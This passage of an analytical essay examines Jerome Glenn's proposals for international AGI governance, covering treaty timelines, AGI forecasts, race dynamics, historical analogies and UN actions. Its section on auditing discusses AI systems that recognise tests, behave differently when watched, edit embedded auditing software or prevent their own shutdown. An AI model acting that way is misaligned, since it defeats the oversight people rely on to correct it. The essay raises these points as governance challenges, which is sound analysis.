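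The objection is strongest against a treaty with fixed technical definitions. It is much weaker against Glenn's proposed observatory, which would track AGI research and warn governments, because the observatory would produce the understanding the critics are asking for.

### How fast governments have acted

Glenn's ten years is a reasonable guess, but past agreements have varied widely.

| Measure | Starting point | End point | Time |
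|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | US proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientific warning, June 1974 | In force, January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Canada's call for a treaty, October 1996 | In force, March 1999 | 2 years 5 months |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States agree to hold talks, 2013 | Decision to start drafting, November 2026 | 13 years |
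| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |
| White House accord | Signature, September 2026 | First deadlines, December 2026 | 3 months |

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most encouraging precedent for a UN AGI Agency, and its founding took only slightly longer than Glenn's three-year target. But a new agency can exist for years before it has much power. The treaty that required most states to accept inspection of all their nuclear material came into force only in 1970.

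The Montreal Protocol took a long time overall, but its last stage was fast. Governments adopted a framework convention with few firm duties in March 1985, and scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months later. The binding protocol followed in September 1987. This pattern fits the framework convention that Glenn proposes, but it also suggests that governments may not hurry until something alarms them. The ozone negotiators also had an advantage, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals.

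Talks on autonomous weapons are the closest match in subject and the least encouraging. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report that The News International carried under the title *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with what BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called a softened agreement to continue for two more years. The states left open whether the rules will be legally binding. If they finish on time, writing the text will have taken 15 years, and no country will have ratified it yet.

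Those talks require consensus, so a single state can block them. The landmine ban was agreed quickly because its supporters left that forum and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Glenn's "committee of the willing" could do the same for AI, but a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies likely to build AGI.

The UN has moved faster on advice than on rules. The General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025). In March 2026, Glenn complained in The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) that the panel would take a year to produce its first findings, during which AI would advance by several generations. The panel published a preliminary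 report that July. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva the following week, but neither the dialogue nor the panel's report binds AI developers.

The fastest recent measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The three months in the table exclude any negotiation before the signing, so the comparison makes the accord look faster than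 it was. The accord also covers no Chinese company, and a firm that breaks a voluntary promise may face little more than embarrassment. Still, Glenn wants a licensing system to provide outside auditors, among other things, and these companies may have them about two years before his 2028 target.

Glenn himself has shown some interest in quicker routes. In his May 2026 slides, he suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, could write model legislation for licensing AGI, which each country could then adopt at its own speed. In the July interview he also spoke of quiet moves towards an agreement between the United States and China. Two governments can settle terms faster than 190, and these two have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. National laws would leave gaps that a developer could exploit by moving elsewhere, which is the best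 reason to keep working on a treaty after the faster measures are in place.

Governments could also try to delay AGI, which is the purpose of the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Some of the industry's leaders want at least the possibility of a halt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that companies could be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". A halt would also need an international agreement, so it would face many of the delays it is meant to offset. But it would need fewer signatures than a UN treaty, and each year it delayed AGI would give the slower negotiations another year.

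### How soon outsiders expect AGI

Forecasts in 2026 range from the present to the middle of the century. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses humans. Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Their objection also counts against Glenn's July remark about ASI, since his definition of AGI includes continual learning and self-improvement.

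Academic researchers have generally given later dates than company leaders. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the results put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Grace's team asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a high bar. The 50% date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, so it is hard to put much weight on any particular year.

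Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Skilled generalist forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. This record gives some support to Glenn's habit of quoting company leaders, as long as readers add a little time to their dates.

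Sceptics can fairly reply that Todd scored short-term forecasts of things like test results and revenue, and that success at those does not show that anyone can date AGI. Nor does a mathematics benchmark measure whether a system can rewrite itself. Russell's 2023 list of what AI still lacked included long-range planning, which looks like a smaller obstacle since GPT-6 Astra. It also included the integration of learning with knowledge, which is close to what the Sydney experts found missing three years later. A few obstacles of this kind could delay AGI in Glenn's sense for a long time while benchmark scores keep rising.

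Glenn's treaty makes most sense if AI progress is slow, as the sceptics expect, because it would then have time to take effect. If negotiations began now and took ten years, and the probability in the Grace survey rose evenly between 2027 and 2047, the chance of AGI arriving before the treaty would be a little over a quarter. Todd's results suggest that this is too low. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that even a low probability of AGI in the next few decades is a significant risk, given the harm it could do. If Schmidt and Altman are right, the treaty would come at least five years too late, and governments would have to depend on national laws, company commitments and any agreement between the United States and China.

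## Whether AGI is the hardest management problem humanity has faced

Glenn often justifies the effort he asks of governments by claiming that AGI is, or could be, the hardest management problem humanity has faced. In 2023 he said that managing AGI "could be the most difficult problem humanity has ever faced" (Mindplex, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI, warns report*, 2023). The April 2024 survey report also used "could be", as did Glenn's statement that September supporting a UN special session on AGI (Angelica, *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, 2024). In *Horizons* in 2025, Glenn wrote that governing AGI "is" the most complex, difficult management problem ever. By August 2026 The Millennium Project had returned to a hedged "may be" in a press release, although it also called AGI the "most consequential and complex issue"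 in history without a hedge.

Glenn gave no reason in *Horizons* for using the firmer verb. He described his project's survey next, but none of its twelve questions asked participants to compare AGI with another problem. The project also quotes Stuart Russell, who said that building AGI before solving its governance would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization". Russell's claim is about the consequences of failure, and a problem with grave consequences can still be easy to solve. Glenn's argument that AGI is hard to manage is in the Commission paper.

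### Three demands at once

Glenn wrote that governance must keep up with AGI as it changes, and preferably anticipate the changes. It must be enforceable everywhere, because otherwise somebody could build an AGI without beneficial initial conditions. It must also exist before AGI does. Each requirement seemed unfeasible to him and the combination impossible, but he thought people had to try because the alternative was to leave ASI to chance.

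Keeping treaty rules up to date with AGI is hard because treaties usually change only when governments ratify amendments, whereas an AGI might rewrite itself overnight. An agency that could update the rules on its own authority would be faster. But governments that joined it would be accepting rules they had not yet seen, so fewer would join if the agency had more freedom.

Participation is already low. UN Geneva (2025) cited a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI initiatives of recent years, and only seven belonged to all of them. Bringing in the rest would either take more time, making the deadline harder to meet, or require weaker terms, leaving less to enforce.

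The deadline requires regulators to write rules for a system nobody has built. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, notes that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Rules based on guesses will need more revision, which makes keeping up even harder. There is also a political difficulty, because rapid progress on governance may become feasible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). If AGI itself caused the crisis, governments would have missed Glenn's deadline, but an accident with a weaker system might frighten them into acting in time.

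The demand to bind everyone is probably the one that can be relaxed most. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, so an agreement among them would cover most of the immediate danger. Glenn worries that the group will grow, and he cited a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most were presumably nowhere near success, but cheaper computing would make success feasible for more of them. A small agreement could therefore provide time to negotiate a larger one.

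Glenn cites the first voyage around the world, human flight and the moon landing to show that people can do what seems impossible. These are poor comparisons because a single team could succeed without everyone else taking part, and others could try again after a failure. Governing AGI as he proposes would require nearly everyone to succeed, possibly on the first attempt.

### Why responsible companies might race

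In *Horizons*, Glenn describes a race to AGI that could happen even if no company were greedy. Company A thinks it is more responsible than Company B, so it feels a duty to get there first. Companies B, C and D think the same about themselves, so they all speed up and may cut corners.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each company puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it wins the race while working carefully, and at 30% if a careful rival wins. Rushing adds ten percentage points to either figure. Companies moving at the same speed have equal chances of winning. A company that rushes alone wins 70% of the time, and one that stays careful while the others rush never wins. Company A would then estimate the overall risk of disaster as follows:

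| | Rivals are careful | Rivals rush |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 25% | 40% |
| A rushes | 23% | 35% |

Rushing looks safer to A whatever its rivals do. The other three make the same calculation, so all four rush and face a 35% risk by their own estimates, when they could have faced 25%.

The result depends heavily on each company believing it is the most responsible, and at most one of the four can be right. If A instead thought the risk was 25% with any careful winner and 35% with any rushed one, rushing alone would raise the risk to 32%, and A would have no reason to start rushing. The example also assumes that the first AGI decides what happens. If rivals could release their own AGIs a month later, winning would do little to protect the world. In practice, the race would continue even if the companies were more modest, because they also want the profits and governments want the power,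 as The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) acknowledges.

A binding agreement to be careful would cut the risk from 35% to 25%, so each company would have a reason to sign even if it thought the others were reckless. But A could still get to 23% by cheating, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties large enough to deter cheating. It would also need to include every serious competitor, since one company rushing outside it would give the others much the same reason to rush as before.

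Some company leaders now want limits that cover their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, was suspicious of how quickly nearly everyone agreed. Still, a company in the race Glenn describes would have good reason to ask for such limits.

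### Uranium, viruses and the Cold War

Glenn argues that AGI is much harder to manage than nuclear energy because uranium "cannot re-write its own atomic code", is not smarter than humans, and reacts in ways that people understand. In the same article he takes hope from the Cold War, when shared fear of an arms race led to agreements that many people had thought impossible. The two views are consistent, because fear can make governments willing to negotiate even if AGI is harder to inspect than uranium. But willingness alone was not enough in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missiles in 1972 partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellites cannot count copies of a program, but large data centres are easier to find, so control of AI chips is the closest equivalent to control of uranium.

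Glenn probably overstates how much uranium's simplicity has helped. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a bomb in 2006. People did the hiding in both cases and could do the same with AGI, which might also hide things itself.

Other writers put more weight on precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. In the week it was published, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

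Disease is in one way a better comparison than uranium, because viruses change their own code. The World Health Organization updates its advice on flu vaccines twice a year in response, so governments have some experience of managing a risk that keeps changing. But a flu virus cannot study the vaccine programme and plan around it, and health officials can recover from a bad season. Precedents like these are good evidence that managing AGI is not impossible, but they do less to refute the claim that it is the hardest management problem, since people could have governed every earlier risk and still find this one more difficult.

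The Cold War is also a less comforting precedent than Glenn suggests. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly (2026) declared that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and added, "We failed." Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and 18 years after Hiroshima. They had already seen what they were afraid of, whereas Glenn needs fear to produce an agreement before anyone has seen an AGI do serious harm.

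### Doubts about UN enforcement

Some participants in Glenn's survey asked why AGI rules would work when the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or the use of landmines and could not enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. According to The Millennium Project, most participants recognised that unregulated AGI threatens everyone and concluded that some global governance is necessary, with national governments enforcing it. National enforcement is the better answer to these doubts, because governments have courts and police, whereas the need for governance doesn't show that the UN can provide it.

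One participant thought trade blocs and military alliances would have more leverage than individual countries. Glenn's project names civil aviation as a field with an agreed global framework. Airlines follow common safety standards partly because countries can refuse to let them land. A large market that refused unlicensed AGI could put similar pressure on a developer that wanted customers, though not on an army or a criminal gang.

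The nuclear record is also better than the doubters imply. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine have them. That would count as a success for most treaties but a failure by Glenn's standard, because a single AGI with bad initial conditions might cause a catastrophe. The problem he describes looks insoluble mainly because he allows no exceptions, and even a more powerful UN would struggle to meet that standard.

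The Millennium Project advised a future UN AGI agency to learn from how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance. The biological treaty is more useful as a warning about broad bans without inspectors than as a model. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, pointed out that it has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining.

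Glenn's ideas for enforcement also need work. In the Commission paper he imagined a treaty authorising Interpol to freeze an unlicensed AGI immediately, but Interpol mainly helps national police forces share information and cannot make arrests. The 2023 study suggested that enforcement might need military capabilities, but many governments would hesitate to sign a treaty that allowed others to use force against their laboratories.

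### Climate change and the meaning of "hardest"

Glenn cites climate change as an example of failure. He writes that people have known the danger for decades and still have no international system that can reverse it. In the Commission paper, he doubted that a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, would be enough for AGI, because that approach had not produced a governance system for the climate.

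Climate change is harder to manage than AGI in some ways and easier in others. Billions of people use fossil fuels, and cutting emissions means changing how they travel, heat their homes and earn a living, whereas far fewer people build advanced AI. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide, while an advanced AI might try to evade monitoring. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting also helps a little, whereas a treaty that covered half the world's AGI developers might help much less if the other half carried on.

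Ranking the two depends on how much weight to give the number of people who must cooperate, the time available, the ease of checking compliance and the room for error, which Glenn has not specified. He could instead compare the chances of failure despite a serious effort, but there is no record from which to calculate them for AGI. Gunitsky (2026) argues in *We're all going to die?* that without past cases, a percentage given for an existential threat expresses someone's confidence, not mathematical odds. It is therefore reasonable to say that AGI "may be the hardest" management problem humanity has faced, but no one knows enough to say that it is.

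### Auditing a system that resists

The strongest reason to think AGI is uniquely hard to manage is that it might interfere with its own inspection. Glenn raised this problem in 2023, asking in the Commission paper whether anyone could inspect an AGI that "does not want to be inspected" and whether developers could stop an algorithm from learning how they evaluate it. He left both questions open, although his licensing plan depends on the answers.

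Software can easily do part of a continuous audit by comparing an AGI's code today with yesterday's copy and reporting any difference. It is much harder to know what the difference means, because a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Auditors would have to rely heavily on watching what the AGI does, and it might behave differently when it recognises a test. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn cited evidence that Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, often recognised alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

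Glenn wants to embed the auditing software in the AGI, which is probably the worst place for it because a system that can edit its own code might edit the auditor too. The auditor would be safer on separate hardware that the AGI cannot alter, with control over the AGI's power and network connection. Regulators could also hold every proposed change until a reviewer approved it, but that would slow the AGI's improvement, and the reviewer would still have to understand the change.

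Survey participants raised more practical problems. One warned that switching off an AGI could itself be destructive, and that human error or an attacker could trigger the switch. The same person suggested shutting down individual modules instead. Another objected that compulsory auditing software does little about developers who ignore the law.

An audit would be easier if it looked for specific abilities instead of general agreement with human values. Glenn's slides include a test from the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down once it could improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Waiting for all four is risky, because a system that had them might be able to prevent the shutdown, so a regulator would do better to step in once the first or second appears.

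In one of the Commission paper's scenarios, the UN uses its own AGI to help govern the others, because nothing else can keep up with them. This would meet Glenn's first demand but violate his third, that governance be in place before AGI exists. Somebody would also have to audit the UN's AGI. The governance model that survey participants rated highest uses narrow AI instead, which avoids this conflict but might be too slow. Continuous audits therefore look feasible for systems that do not try to defeat them or cannot yet do so. A licence based on such an audit would become less reliable as the AGI became more capable.

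### What Glenn asked of the UN, and what it has done

Glenn took his case to the UN through the panel he chaired for the Council of Presidents. The panel's members, who served in a personal capacity, included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. The panel released its report on 28 May 2025 and submitted it to the president of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A council of former presidents cannot commit the UN to anything, though NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the report as a warning from the UN itself. The panel wanted a special session of the Assembly to consider four proposals.

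| Proposal | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global AGI observatory | Track research and give governments early warnings | The UN's scientific panel covers AI generally but has no working group on AGI |
| Certification system | Identify best practices and verify that an AGI is secure, controlled, honest and aligned with human values | No UN system exists |
| Framework convention on AGI | Agree on shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits | A non-profit is working on a draft, but states have not begun negotiations |
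| Feasibility study for a UN AGI agency | Find out whether something like the International Atomic Energy Agency could work | Glenn was still seeking a resolution to start the study in May |

The observatory would be the easiest to create because governments could share information without agreeing on rules. The OECD has already started part of this work. In June 2025 it announced indicators for measuring progress towards AGI, as Glenn noted in his November 2025 slides. Certification would be the hardest because it relies on audits that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. As for the agency, Glenn warned in the Commission paper that a body like the atomic energy agency would probably be "too static" for AGI. He thought a new kind of institution, run jointly by governments, businesses and others, might be the most effective but also the hardest to set up. A feasibility study would let the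 UN compare the two kinds of institution before choosing.

The UN has done more about AI in general than about AGI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI, and another proposed by China on helping countries develop their AI capacity. Glenn called them good beginnings that "do not address managing AGI". The same year a UN advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one. The report helped bring about the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

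In July 2026, the scientific panel mainly warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. This supports Glenn's first demand, although the panel was discussing AI as a whole. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network to help countries build AI skills, a global AI fund and an initiative on environmental transparency at the Geneva dialogue that month. They describe the UN as a leading force in AI governance based on human rights. That is fair, but none of the measures Guterres announced would stop a company from building or releasing an AGI.

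The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will draw on the scientific panel's next annual report, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres will have left office by then. His successor could press for Glenn's special session, but under the UN Charter only the Security Council or a majority of member states can request one, and in May 2026 Glenn was still looking for governments that would do so.
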